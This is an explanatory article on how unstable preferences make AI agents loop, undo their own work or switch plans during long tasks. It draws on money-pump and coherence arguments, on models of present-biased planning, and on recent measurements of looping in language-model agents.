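# Looping, self-undoing and plan thrashing: what unstable preferences cost an AI agent during a long task

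## What does it mean for an agent to undo its own work by changing its preferences?

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that works on a task one action at a time. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Philosophers often discuss inconsistent preferences through stories in which a clever trader exploits them to drain somebody's money. But an agent with inconsistent preferences can also lose without a trader, by doing a piece of work and later undoing it.

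Suppose a coding agent has 40 steps to make a program's tests pass. The program reads dates with library A. At step 5 the agent decides that library B would be better, and by step 18 it has rewritten every file that used A. At step 19, although nothing has gone wrong with B, the agent decides that A was better after all, and it spends until step 31 restoring A file by file. It starts on the bug that made the tests fail only after that, and it still hasn't fixed the bug by step 40.

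An episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to its end or cut-off, and the trajectory is the recorded sequence of what the agent observed and did in it. The limit of 40 steps comes from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, step limits and stopping rules. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it earns more reward, and a developer training the agent this way would judge the episode by its return, the total reward from it. If the task gives one point for passing tests and nothing otherwise, the return here is zero, although the agent worked competently throughout. About two thirds of that work had no net effect on the program.

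### Reversals, cycles and ordinary changes of plan

At step 19 the agent had a preference reversal, meaning that it changed which of two options it favoured without new information that would justify the change. If it had run a test at step 18 and found that B cannot read dates before 1970, which the program needs to do, going back to A would have been the right decision, even though the agent would have lost the same thirteen steps. The two trajectories might look nearly alike, but only in the second does the agent learn something between its two decisions that bears on the choice.

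An agent can also undo its work through a random slip, without any change in its preferences. Language models usually sample their outputs from a probability distribution, so an agent that strongly prefers B will occasionally issue a command that brings back A. If it notices the result, it will restore B, whereas an agent whose preference has reversed will carry on with A. A single trajectory may not be enough to tell the two apart, but rerunning the episode from the same point helps, since a slip should appear in only a few of the reruns.

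In studying agents, it is useful to define a preference as whatever ranking guides the choice at the time, because one can then count how often the ranking changes. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a work of philosophy, uses a stricter definition, under which someone who ranks an option first now and last a moment later has no genuine preference about it. On that view, the coding agent never preferred B and only acted for a while as though it did. The stability that the strict definition requires can still be treated as a property that an agent may have or lack. This property, within-episode preference stability, means ranking the same options the same way throughout one episode unless relevant information changes.

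An agent has cyclic preferences, a different sort of inconsistency, when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on decision theory, gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when he can't taste a difference. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he likes three better. So he prefers one to two, two to three, and three to one. An agent can hold all three rankings throughout an episode, and so count as stable by the definition above, but still never settle, because whichever option it has, it prefers another.

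Looping, self-undoing and plan thrashing describe what an observer sees in an agent's trajectory, whatever the cause. An agent loops when it returns to an earlier state or repeats a sequence of actions without making progress. For example, it searches a file for a function, finds nothing, opens the file again and runs the same search. Self-undoing is when an agent reverses its own progress on the task, as when it writes a working fix and then deletes it while tidying up. In plan thrashing, the agent switches between plans so often that it completes none of them. It might start to patch a parser, leave that to rewrite the settings file, and then drop both to try an older version of the program.

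These definitions deliberately leave out preferences, because an agent can repeat work without any change in what it prefers. For example, if the harness has dropped the early steps from the agent's memory, the agent may repeat a search because it has no record of the first one.

### From the money pump to wasted time

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off than if it had made none. Gustafsson opens with a job candidate in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference in pay matters more to her than the title.

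The dean knows all this. For a bribe of $20 he swaps her A for C. For another $20 he swaps C for B, and for a third he swaps B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean offers her C again. She wanted every one of these trades. If preferring one thing to another always means preferring it by some margin, however small, then there is some price she will pay for each trade.

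This candidate treats each offer as if it were the last. If she had known the dean's whole plan, she could have worked backwards from the last offer, where she would pay to get A back. Giving up C for B therefore means ending with A and less money, which she likes less than C. So she would pay one bribe, keep C and stop. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, concludes from this kind of reasoning that the money pump works only on agents too stupid to plan, and that their stupidity causes the harm, whatever their preferences.

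That seems too quick, because Gustafsson also has a version that works against people who plan ahead. Suppose the dean announces that he will offer her a slightly worse-paid version of A, then B, then C, and that the talks end as soon as she accepts something. If she refuses all three, she keeps A as it stands. She knows that at the end she would take C over A, so when B comes up, her real choice is between B and C, and she would take B. At the start, then, her real choice is between B and the worse version of A. She takes the worse version of A, although three refusals would have left her with the full salary. Planning ahead doesn't prevent this loss unless she can bind herself in advance to refusing.

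An agent can undo its own work even without a dean. For example, an agent might be in a room with apples in one corner, bananas in another and carrots in a third. It would rather be near the bananas than the apples, near the carrots than the bananas, and near the apples than the carrots. Like the candidate on her first visit, it looks only one move ahead. It starts at the apples and walks to the bananas, then to the carrots, then back to the apples. If each walk takes five steps and the episode lasts 60, the agent makes four full circuits and finishes where it began. Nobody has taken anything from it, but it has used up all its time.

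Returning to the starting point isn't necessarily a loss, as nostalgebraist points out. If the three positions contain everything the agent cares about, being back at the apples after ten thousand circuits is exactly as good as never having left. Going round can be bad only if the agent uses up something else on the way. In the money pump, the agent spends money it doesn't get back, a fact about the world that the diagram of preferences leaves out. nostalgebraist pictures the full situation as a corkscrew, where each turn brings the agent back to the same holding with less cash.

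A step limit works the same way. If the task was to carry the apples to the kitchen, an agent beside them can still do it with 60 steps left, but not with none. The coding agent that switched between two libraries is another example, even without a cycle of three. It had library A at step 5 and again at step 31, with 26 fewer steps left to fix the bug.

### The conjecture

From here it is a short way to a claim about training. In steps:

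1. An agent that reverses its preferences partway through an episode wastes steps, because it undoes or abandons work it has already paid for.
2. Wasted steps lower the return.
3. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of behaviour that leads to low return.
4. So reinforcement learning on long tasks selects for within-episode preference stability.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the waste with two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat, so they won't get far towards either. That seems right, but whether the waste lowers the return depends on the task. The coding agent would probably have fixed the bug and earned its point if the harness had allowed 400 steps instead of 40. How much a reversal lowers the return in general has to be calculated. The inference from less waste to stable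 preferences is even weaker, because a habit of finishing what it started would save an agent the same steps.

Coherence arguments hold that an agent can lose things it values for no gain if its preferences don't fit expected utility maximisation, the rule of giving each outcome a value and choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out what else has to be true before an agent that is open to such losses reforms itself. The agent has to be able to detect the flaw, which may be buried in the logical relations among all its preferences. The likely loss has to be big enough to be worth fixing. The agent also has to treat the loss as a reason to reform, when it could just as well infer that losing the money was fine because every trade along the way was an improvement. Finally,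 it has to be able to alter its own preferences.

When those conditions hold, there is pressure towards consistency, other things being equal. AI Impacts calls this a coherence force, but says it may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Grace points out, for example, that after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of gambles on which many people's choices break the rules of expected utility.

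Reinforcement learning doesn't require the coding agent to notice that it went back and forth, to mind, or to know how to change itself. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters from outside, using only the trajectories and their returns. Grace lists this route, selection procedures directed at success, alongside self-reform and competition between coherent and incoherent agents. But her argument is almost entirely about self-reform. She expects the other routes to work similarly and says that she hasn't thought them through. She is also the main author of the AI Impacts page, so the two texts amount to one line of thought. They make the conjecture plausible but do little to establish it.

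AI Impacts doubts that, when the pressure for consistency comes from an agent's makers, coherence adds anything beyond their wish that the agent share their preferences. That looks right for reinforcement learning, and it doesn't weaken the conjecture. Returns are numbers, so if one episode scores higher than a second, and the second higher than a third, the first also scores higher than the third. Training that pushes an agent towards higher return therefore measures it against a consistent ranking, whatever its own rankings were like at the start.

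### An agent that likes going in circles

The examples so far count as waste only if the agent wanted the bug fixed or the fruit carried, and perhaps it didn't. Grace describes an objection along these lines, which she credits to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah among others. Any behaviour is ideal under some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. One such function gives 1 if the agent does exactly what it in fact does, given the entire history so far, and 0 otherwise. By that standard, even a creature that lies on the ground twitching is a perfect maximiser. A more ordinary example is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He ends up where he started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped him, because he wanted the trip.

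By the same reasoning, the coding agent may have wanted the history in which it installs B, restores A and runs out of steps. If so, it got what it wanted and, by its own standards, wasted nothing.

Gustafsson answers a similar objection, in which the job candidate cares about whether she could have kept contract A for free. He argues that if people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. He would therefore treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This rule is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but it does not constrain a machine that cares about the difference.

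Grace replies that an outsider's ability to make up a preference that fits the agent's behavior doesn't show that the agent has it. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy where they are, while the other is stuck because one person wants to go to the mountains and the other wants to go to the sea. The cars look identical from the street, but the conflict inside the second is real and will probably move the car sooner or later. The reply is convincing, but applying it to a particular agent requires knowing what is going on inside that agent, which can't be determined from its trajectory alone.

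The conjecture doesn't depend on either answer, because training scores the agent by the task's reward, whatever the agent wants. Suppose two agents each replace A with B, put A back, and then run out of steps. One changed its mind along the way, while the other wanted exactly this sequence from the start and got it. Both earn zero, and the algorithm makes that sequence of actions less likely in both. Grace gives a similar example of a creature that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays but only ten on other days. The creature isn't incoherent and has no reason of its own to change, but its makers have good reason to change it if they value red balls the same all week.

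So the argument is about selection rather than rationality, and it has to be judged differently. A money-pump argument, if it works, shows that the job candidate is irrational even if she never meets a dean, because it needs only a possible situation in which she pays for what she could have kept. Training selects against reversals only if they cause actual losses. If reversals are rare on the training tasks, cause little loss, or are hard for the algorithm to pick out from everything else in a long episode, training will discourage them only weakly, however irrational they may be. If a task rewards going in circles, as a guard robot's patrol does, training will favour circling.

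The conjectured training pressure also applies only to preference changes that reduce reward. An agent that uses library A in one episode and library B in the next, for no reason, loses no reward as long as both libraries work, so the conjecture doesn't imply that training would make it settle on one.

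## How much does a change of preference in the middle of a task cost?

The coding agent lost the whole reward when it switched libraries only because its step limit was tight. Four models show which other features of a task make the loss from a reversal large. The models use no data from real agents, but they are simple enough to give exact losses.

### An agent that decides from the current state alone

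Suppose an agent works in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, and chooses its actions based only on its current state. If the agent returns to an earlier state before finishing, it will never finish.

To see why, suppose the agent is in the same state at steps 10 and 25. It makes the same choice both times and the environment responds the same way, so the state at step 26 is the same as at step 11. Step 27 then repeats step 12, and the agent goes through the same 15 steps forever. If the task has M possible states, the agent either finishes within M steps or never finishes.

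The agent that walks in a loop from the apples to the bananas to the carrots never finishes, and neither does a coding agent that prefers B whenever the program uses A, and A whenever it uses B. If only finishing earns a reward, these agents earn nothing, and a larger step limit doesn't help.

A language model agent can escape a loop in two ways. It normally has a record of its earlier steps, so its situation at step 25 differs slightly from its situation at step 10. It also samples its outputs, so it may choose differently the next time round. If a circuit takes 15 steps and the agent has a one in ten chance of leaving at the end of each circuit, it loses about 150 steps on average. With a one in a hundred chance, it loses about 1,500. The deterministic model is the extreme case, where the record doesn't affect the choice and the agent always picks its favourite option.

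### Losing one unit or losing everything

Now suppose reversals happen at random. The task has N units, say 20 files to convert. At each step the agent completes a unit with probability p or undoes one with probability q = 1 − p. If it has no finished units, an undo wastes the step.

Let T(k) be the expected number of steps to get from k finished units to k + 1. The agent always needs at least one step. With probability q that step goes backwards, and then the agent has to regain the lost unit, which takes T(k−1) steps on average, before it is back where it was and needs another T(k). So:

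T(k) = 1 + q[T(k−1) + T(k)]

From zero finished units the agent just tries until it succeeds, so T(0) = 1/p. Solving the equation gives T(k) = [1 − (q/p)^(k+1)]/(p − q), and adding up the N stages gives the expected time for the whole task:

N/(p − q) − [q/(p − q)²][1 − (q/p)^N]

The first term reflects the agent's average gain of p − q units per step. The second corrects for steps when the agent is at zero and has no units to lose.

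For 20 units, the formula gives about 25 steps when q is 0.1, about 90 when it is 0.4 and about 156 when it is 0.45. At q = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, but the equation for T(k) still works and gives N(N + 1), or 420 steps. At q = 0.6 the task takes nearly 50,000 steps. But the delay becomes severe only once the agent undoes units almost as often as it completes them. An agent that undoes a unit on every tenth step loses only about five steps over the whole task.

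The result is very different if a reversal destroys all the progress so far, as when an agent decides that its whole approach was wrong and deletes the lot. Let this happen with probability r at each step, and let the agent otherwise complete one unit. Write E(k) for the expected time until k units stand finished. To have k + 1, the agent must first get to k and take one more step, and with probability r that step sends it back to the beginning:

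E(k+1) = E(k) + 1 + r·E(k+1)

So E(k+1) = [E(k) + 1]/(1 − r). Every additional unit divides the running total by 1 − r again, which is why the time grows exponentially. For N units, starting from E(0) = 0, it comes to:

[(1 − r)^(−N) − 1]/r

At r = 0.05, the expected number of steps is about 36 for 20 units and about 3,360 for 100. The table compares the expected steps for the two kinds of reversal.

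| Chance of a reversal at each step | 20 units, one undone | 100 units, one undone | 20 units, all lost | 100 units, all lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 102 | 22 | 173 |
| 5% | 22 | 111 | 36 | 3,360 |
| 10% | 25 | 125 | 72 | 376,000 |

A task five times as long takes about five times as many steps if each reversal undoes one unit of work, but over ninety times as many if each reversal destroys all progress and the reversal rate is 5%. An agent that seems only slightly unreliable on short tasks can therefore be useless on long ones, even if it reverses no more often.

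With a step limit, the difference affects the chance of finishing. If an agent has twice the minimum number of steps and each step has a 5% chance of wiping out all its progress, it completes the 20-unit task about 72% of the time (0.95^20 for a clean run, plus the chance of restarting early enough), but the 100-unit task less than 4% of the time. If those steps undo only one unit instead, it almost always completes both tasks.

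In both models, the chance of a reversal is the same at every step, whatever has happened before. Real reversals may come in clusters or become rarer near the end of the task, which would change the numbers. But the amount of work each reversal destroys would still matter a great deal.

The economist Herbert Simon made the same point with a story about two watchmakers, which appears in Hapgood's *simons watchmakers and the future of courseware* (2016). Each watch has 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles his in one go and has to start again whenever someone interrupts him, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. With a one in a hundred chance of an interruption at each part, Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. An MIT web page with questions about the story credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out that this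 calculation is off by a factor of two. The formula above gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of nearly 2,000, which is consistent with her correction.

Hora is interrupted as often as Tempus but loses less work each time. Similarly, if the agent with the 100-unit task could save its work after every ten units, so that a reversal undid only the work since the last save, it would need about 134 steps instead of 3,360, even though it changed its mind at the same rate.

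### Routes that change after the first step

The reversals so far have had no specified cause. In one economic model, they come from present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) extends this to a general model that represents a task as a graph, where nodes are stages of progress, arrows are actions, and each arrow has a cost. The agent has to get from a start node to a goal node at the lowest total cost. At every node, it works out the best route to the goal, but divides every cost after the next step by a bias factor b. It takes one step along that route, then recalculates from the new node.

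In their opening example b is 2, so the agent halves all later costs. It can choose among three routes:

- through a and b, with costs 16, 2 and 2, a true total of 20;
- through c and d, with costs 8, 8 and 8, a true total of 24;
- through c and e, with costs 8, 2 and 16, a true total of 26.

At the start these look like 18, 16 and 17, so the agent goes to c, intending to continue through d. When it recalculates at c, going through d looks like 8 + 4 = 12 and going through e looks like 2 + 8 = 10. So it goes through e, for a total of 26 when 20 would have been enough.

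This is a full preference reversal. At the start the agent ranked the route through d above the route through e, but at c it ranked them the other way round, even though it had learned nothing in between. The reversal accounts for only two of the six wasted units. The other four come from the bad first choice, because the agent would have used 24 units even if it had stuck to its plan.

The agent may also give up. Kleinberg and Oren add a reward at the goal, which the agent halves like any other future quantity, and let the agent quit whenever the remaining cost looks greater than the reward. Suppose a task has two steps, costing 1 and 4, and a reward of 7. At the start the agent sees a cost of 1 + 2 = 3 and a reward of 3.5, so it begins. After the first step, the cost of 4 is due immediately and is no longer halved, but the agent still sees a reward of 3.5, so it quits. It has incurred a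 cost of 1 and gets no reward, although finishing would have given it a net gain of 2.

Removing an option can prevent this. In another of their examples, a student has three weeks to do two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Passing the course is worth 16. With b = 2, she does no project in the first week. At the start of the second, doing one project now and one later looks like 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both to the last week looks like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In the last week, she drops out because doing both projects takes 9 and the reward looks like only 8. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, she finishes the course with a total effort of 9.

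Choosing which options to remove is harder in general than in this example. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014), in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, proved that finding a set of deletions that gets the agent to the goal is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. More recent work is about making the agent pass through particular tasks on its way. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) allows a designer to add options as well as delete them. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, give a method that is efficient when the graph is close enough to a tree and its routes have only a few different total costs.

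Kleinberg and Oren's graphs have no cycles, so an agent can change its route or abandon the task but can never return to a node it has left. The model therefore doesn't cover looping.

### How large the loss can get

A total of 26 instead of 20 is a modest loss, but repeated reversals can make the loss enormous. Kleinberg and Oren start from a story the economist George Akerlof told about himself. He had a package to send, and every day he decided to send it the next day. Suppose that sending it takes c units of effort and each day's delay adds a loss of x. He puts it off whenever (b − 1)c is greater than x, and since nothing changes overnight, he puts it off every day until no days are left.

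In Akerlof's story each delay adds the same amount to the cost, while Kleinberg and Oren make the cost of finishing grow by a constant factor. On day j the agent can finish at a cost of μ^j or wait for free, where μ is slightly smaller than b. Finishing tomorrow always seems to cost μ^(j+1)/b, which is less than μ^j, so the agent always waits. When it finishes after n days, the cost is μ^n, up from 1 at the start. With b = 2 and μ = 1.9, ten days of waiting raise the cost from 1 to about 613.

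An agent with the same bias that kept to its first plan would have waited one day, at a cost of 1.9. In any of these graphs, such an agent's cost is at most b times the optimum. Because the agent divides later costs by b, its estimate for a route is never above the true cost and never below the true cost divided by b. It picks the route with the lowest estimate, so that route's true cost is at most b times that of the best route. When b = 2, the bias alone can therefore at most double the cost, and it takes repeated reconsideration to reach 613.

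The graph in the waiting example is a fan, which is a chain of nodes that each link directly to one shared node, the goal. Kleinberg and Oren proved that only graphs containing a big fan allow losses this large. More exactly, for any λ > 1 there is a fraction ε > 0 such that, in every large enough graph with n nodes, if the total weight of the agent's path is more than λ^n times the minimum, the graph contains a fan with a chain of at least εn nodes. A graph contains a fan in this sense if you can produce the fan by ignoring the direction of the arrows, deleting some nodes and links, and merging connected groups of nodes into single nodes.

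In the proof, the biased agent never steps to a node where the remaining cost is more than b times what it was at the previous node. Its remaining cost can therefore become very large only by passing through every level in between. From the last node the agent visits at each level, the lowest-cost route to the goal never touches the rest of the agent's path. It can't meet the later part, because finishing from there costs more, or the earlier part, because the graph would then have a cycle. The agent's path and these unused routes together form the fan.

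Tang and colleagues made the bound exact. If a graph doesn't contain a fan with a chain of k nodes, the agent expends at most b^(k−2) times the optimal effort, and some graphs reach that limit. With b = 2 and no fan of five, for example, the agent expends at most eight times the optimal effort. So a biased agent risks wasting a very large amount of effort only on tasks that let it repeatedly put off the same difficult step as that step gets harder.

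Many tasks aren't like that. In *Present-Biased Optimization*, Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2021) study an agent that must select items until it has enough, such as books that together cover a list of topics. The agent always takes the easiest item in its current plan and then plans again. If it takes k items, its total effort is at most k times the optimum, whereas on an arbitrary graph the loss can be exponential in k.

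The way an agent breaks ties can also affect how much time it loses. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) describes a reviewer who can either spend six hours writing his reviews today or spend three hours on a distraction and write them tomorrow. With b = 2, both options look like six hours. If he tosses a coin each day from Monday to Thursday to decide, and has to finish on Friday, he spends about 8.8 hours on average and 18 in the worst case. The paper also shows that on some larger graphs, the gap between lucky and unlucky tie-breaking grows exponentially with the number of nodes. An agent that is nearly indifferent at each step can therefore lose a lot over a whole task.

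### Lost ground, foresight and smaller steps

In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016) draw a new bias at every step, which brings the task graphs close to the model in which a reversal undoes one unit. In one example, a runner is training for a marathon. Each training run takes a little effort and raises her fitness by one level, while each morning in bed takes none and lowers it by one. On a third of the days she has no bias and trains, and on the rest a bias of 3 keeps her in bed. Her fitness therefore follows a random walk that moves down twice as often as up. She spends most of her time near the bottom, repeatedly working for fitness that she then loses. Because Gravin and colleagues label each state with its day, the graph still has no cycles, even though she keeps returning to the same fitness level.

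They then sort tasks by how much ground the agent can lose:

- If the agent can end up further from the goal than it was at the start, the cost can grow exponentially with the number of days n. A bias drawn evenly from between 1 and 3 is enough for a cost that grows like 1.125^n.
- If the agent can lose progress but never be worse off than at the start, it pays at most n times the optimum.
- If it can't lose progress at all, it pays at most a constant multiple of the optimum, provided that its bias comes close enough to 1 often enough.

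In the example for the last case, a skier can rent skis every weekend or buy a pair. Because the price of skis stays the same, the skier needs only one clear-headed weekend to buy a pair and stop wasting money on rentals. A skier whose bias is always 3 may rent all season.

The second of these limits is compatible with the exponential times in the table, even though an agent there that loses everything is also never worse off than at the start. Gravin and colleagues fix the number of days, and their runner can always run the marathon unprepared on the last day, with a penalty. An agent that must have 100 finished units at the same time has no such alternative.

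Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, show that an agent often does better if it foresees its own reversals. Suppose finishing a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and b is 2, so the agent counts today's effort double. An agent unaware of its bias compares 2 for today with 1.5 for tomorrow and waits. On Friday it compares 3 with 2.25, waits again and spends 2.25 on Saturday. An agent that knows its bias realises on Thursday that if it waits, it will not finish until Saturday, so it compares 2 with 2.25 and does the work at once. In general, such an agent spends at most b times the minimum effort and never starts a task that it will later abandon. If it underestimates its bias, the loss can be exponential again.

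When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, knowing about its own bias can leave it worse off. Suppose it can collect a reward only once, and the reward starts at 1 and grows by half every day for ten days, to about 58. With b = 2, an agent aware of its bias knows that it would collect the reward tomorrow if it waited. So it compares 1 now, which looks like 2, with 1.5 tomorrow, and takes the 1. The unaware agent keeps expecting to wait until the end, but takes about 38 on the ninth day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an unaware agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while an aware one may get an exponentially small share.

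Splitting up the work can also make a reversal less likely, in addition to limiting how much work it destroys, as Hora's subassemblies do in Simon's story. In *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, Halpern and Saraf (2023) let a designer divide a demanding step into chunks, and the agent can still change course after each one. The agent exaggerates only the effort of the next chunk, by a factor b, so the whole step seems less demanding. If the step is on the route that takes the least effort and the designer can make only two chunks, the first should contain (b − 1)/(2b − 1) of the work. With b = 2, that is a third, and the agent then treats the whole step as if its bias were 4/3. With enough chunks on every step, the agent's worst-case total effort falls from an exponential multiple of the minimum to a constant multiple.

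### When a reversal costs nothing

These models measure steps and costs, but reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its return. With a limit of 400 steps, the coding agent's detour would leave its return unchanged, so training would not discourage the switch.

A delay is harmless in this way only if three conditions all hold. The first is that the step budget has enough slack, and how much is enough depends on how much work a reversal destroys. If the agent undoes one unit of a 20-unit task on four steps in ten, 400 steps are almost always enough to finish. If one step in twenty wipes out all progress on a 100-unit task, the agent finishes within 400 steps less than one time in ten.

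Second, there must be no discounting. Developers often multiply a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a delay of 26 steps reduces the coding agent's point to 77% of what it would have been, and with 0.999 to about 97%. Third, there must be no penalty per step. If the developer subtracts 0.01 points per step, the detour lowers the agent's total by 0.26 points even if the agent has plenty of steps left.

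Where these conditions fail, a quick undo can still bring the number of wasted steps close to zero. Programmers use version control, software that stores earlier versions of their files. With it, the coding agent could have restored library A in one command instead of rewriting the files one by one, and the detour would have taken about 14 steps instead of 26. The agent would still have lost its work on B unless it had stored that version too, in which case any later switch between the two would take a single step.

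But a quick undo can still lose a lot of work. A single reversal can delete every change the agent hasn't stored with one command, as in the columns of the table with the greatest losses. A reversal sets the agent back very little only if the agent can recover the discarded work just as quickly.

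## How often do AI agents loop, undo their work or abandon subgoals?

Applying the formulas for lost time to a real agent requires knowing how often it reverses itself and how much work each reversal destroys. Loops are easier to measure than either of these, because a program can find repeated actions in a log without knowing why the agent took them. Self-undoing and abandoned subgoals are harder to measure, because someone has to decide what was progress and which parts of the task the agent still had to do. As a result, some studies from 2026 give precise figures for loops, while the large studies of agent failure mention the other two patterns mostly in examples.

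### Counting repeated actions

*TIDE* (2026) measures loops for 17 language models in five text-based environments. Each model gets 100 tasks in each of BlocksWorld (stacking blocks in a given arrangement), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole) and Sudoku. It also gets 140 household chores in AlfWorld and 500 shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

The method treats a trajectory as a path from state to state. A cycle is a stretch of the path that ends in the state where it began, without visiting any state twice along the way. An action that changes nothing, such as walking into a wall, is a cycle of one step. A cycle counts as a loop only if it comes straight after an identical cycle, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is then:

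LR = actions spent in loops / all actions

Suppose an agent walks into the same wall five times in a row during an episode of 20 actions. All five collisions count as cycles, but only the last four count as loops, because the agent might have learned something from the first. The loop ratio is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

By this measure, the agent that walked from the apples to the bananas to the carrots and back, four times in 60 steps, has a loop ratio of 75%. The coding agent that replaced library A with B and then restored A has a loop ratio of zero, because it did so only once. An agent that alternates between two failing commands also scores zero, since no cycle matches the one just before it. The loop ratio is therefore a conservative count of repetition and doesn't measure self-undoing.

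The table gives loop ratios and success rates for eight of the models in two of the environments.

| Model | FrozenLake: loop ratio | FrozenLake: tasks solved | WebShop: loop ratio | WebShop: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 6% | 17.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 61% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 59% | 36.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 12% | 2.1% | 20.8% |
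| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4% | 62% | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 99% | 9.2% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 100% | 0.0% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 97% | 0.0% | 41.0% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, spends about a third of its actions on loops in each of these two environments, but only 0.3% in AlfWorld. The two DeepSeek models and the two Gemini 2.5 models in the study spend at most 1.0% of their actions on loops in any environment.

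*TIDE* concludes that larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family, which holds in most cases. In BlocksWorld, for example, the loop ratio falls from 15.8% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 1.0% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. But in FrozenLake, the larger Qwen model loops slightly more than the smaller one, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama loops more than the 8-billion-parameter one (9.5% against 5.4%).

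Loops are also common among agents that operate phones and desktop computers by looking at screenshots. *TIDE* applies the same formula to existing logs of such agents, counting two screenshots as the same state if an image model rates them as almost identical. This test might miss a small change, such as a ticked box. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for this kind of work, has a loop ratio of 44.8% on Android phone tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a loop ratio of 1.4% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, but 21.6% on a similar set for Windows. A low loop ratio in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a model will have a low ratio in another.

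### A stronger model on harder tasks

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every FrozenLake task, so harder tasks give a better idea of whether strong models loop. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks in which the agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, it must turn on all the lights in a network, but each switch works only when certain other lights are in the right state, and the agent doesn't know which. In another, it must install compatible versions of software packages. The other two involve trading shares and running an electricity grid.

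The best performer was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which solved 44% of the light puzzles and 66% of the package tasks. Xu and colleagues read 47 of its failed trajectories by hand and found:

- poor exploration in 38, where the agent settled on a strategy without testing alternatives;
- memory problems in 27, where it had gathered the relevant information but failed to use it later;
- repeated invalid actions in 13, despite explicit messages that they had failed;
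- an inability to plan in 2.

These categories overlap, so the 47 trajectories received 80 labels in all.

Thirteen out of 47, or about 28%, is the share of failed runs that contain any such repetition. It isn't directly comparable to the loop ratios of 1% or less for large models in *TIDE*, which measure the share of all actions in all runs. Suppose an agent fails five of 100 equally long runs, and loops make up a fifth of its actions in each failed run and none in the others. Its loop ratio is only 1%, although every failed run contains a loop.

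The 28% is also uncertain. Each model attempted each task four times, so the reported success rates imply that Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed about 190 of its 360 runs, excluding the trading environment, which has no pass mark. The hand analysis covers about a quarter of that number, and the other failures may be different.

The harness may have affected the behaviour too. It showed the agent its earlier actions and their results but not its earlier reasoning, so the agent could see that a switch had failed but not why it had tried it. Lowering the limit on history from 200 past turns to 100 raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's success on the package tasks from 66% to 77%.

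Xu and colleagues also computed a loop ratio for the light and package tasks. They count a repeat when the agent takes the same action in the same state twice in a row, without progress. They require the same state because retrying a switch is a sensible experiment if other lights have changed. The rules are deterministic, so retrying it is otherwise pointless. Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer tasks, and none with a high ratio did well. This study and *TIDE* share some authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

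Gemini 3 Pro Preview was among the strongest models available when the study began, but Google has since released better ones. So the loop counts from these two studies can't establish how often the newest agents loop. They show that a strong model can keep repeating an action that has just failed, at least when it doesn't understand the rules of the task.

### Do loops cause failure?

*TIDE* compares looping with a performance score that rewards early success. The score is the area under a curve showing the share of tasks solved by each step, so a model that solves its tasks in ten steps scores higher than one that needs twenty. In FrozenLake, tasks with more looping have significantly lower scores for all four models compared. In OSWorld, UI-TARS-72B-DPO scores 26.3 out of 100 on trajectories without loops and 5.3 on trajectories with them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 9.0 and 6.9.

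Part of this relation is arithmetic, because each action spent in a loop uses up a step, which delays any later success and so lowers the score. The rest could arise even if loops did no harm.

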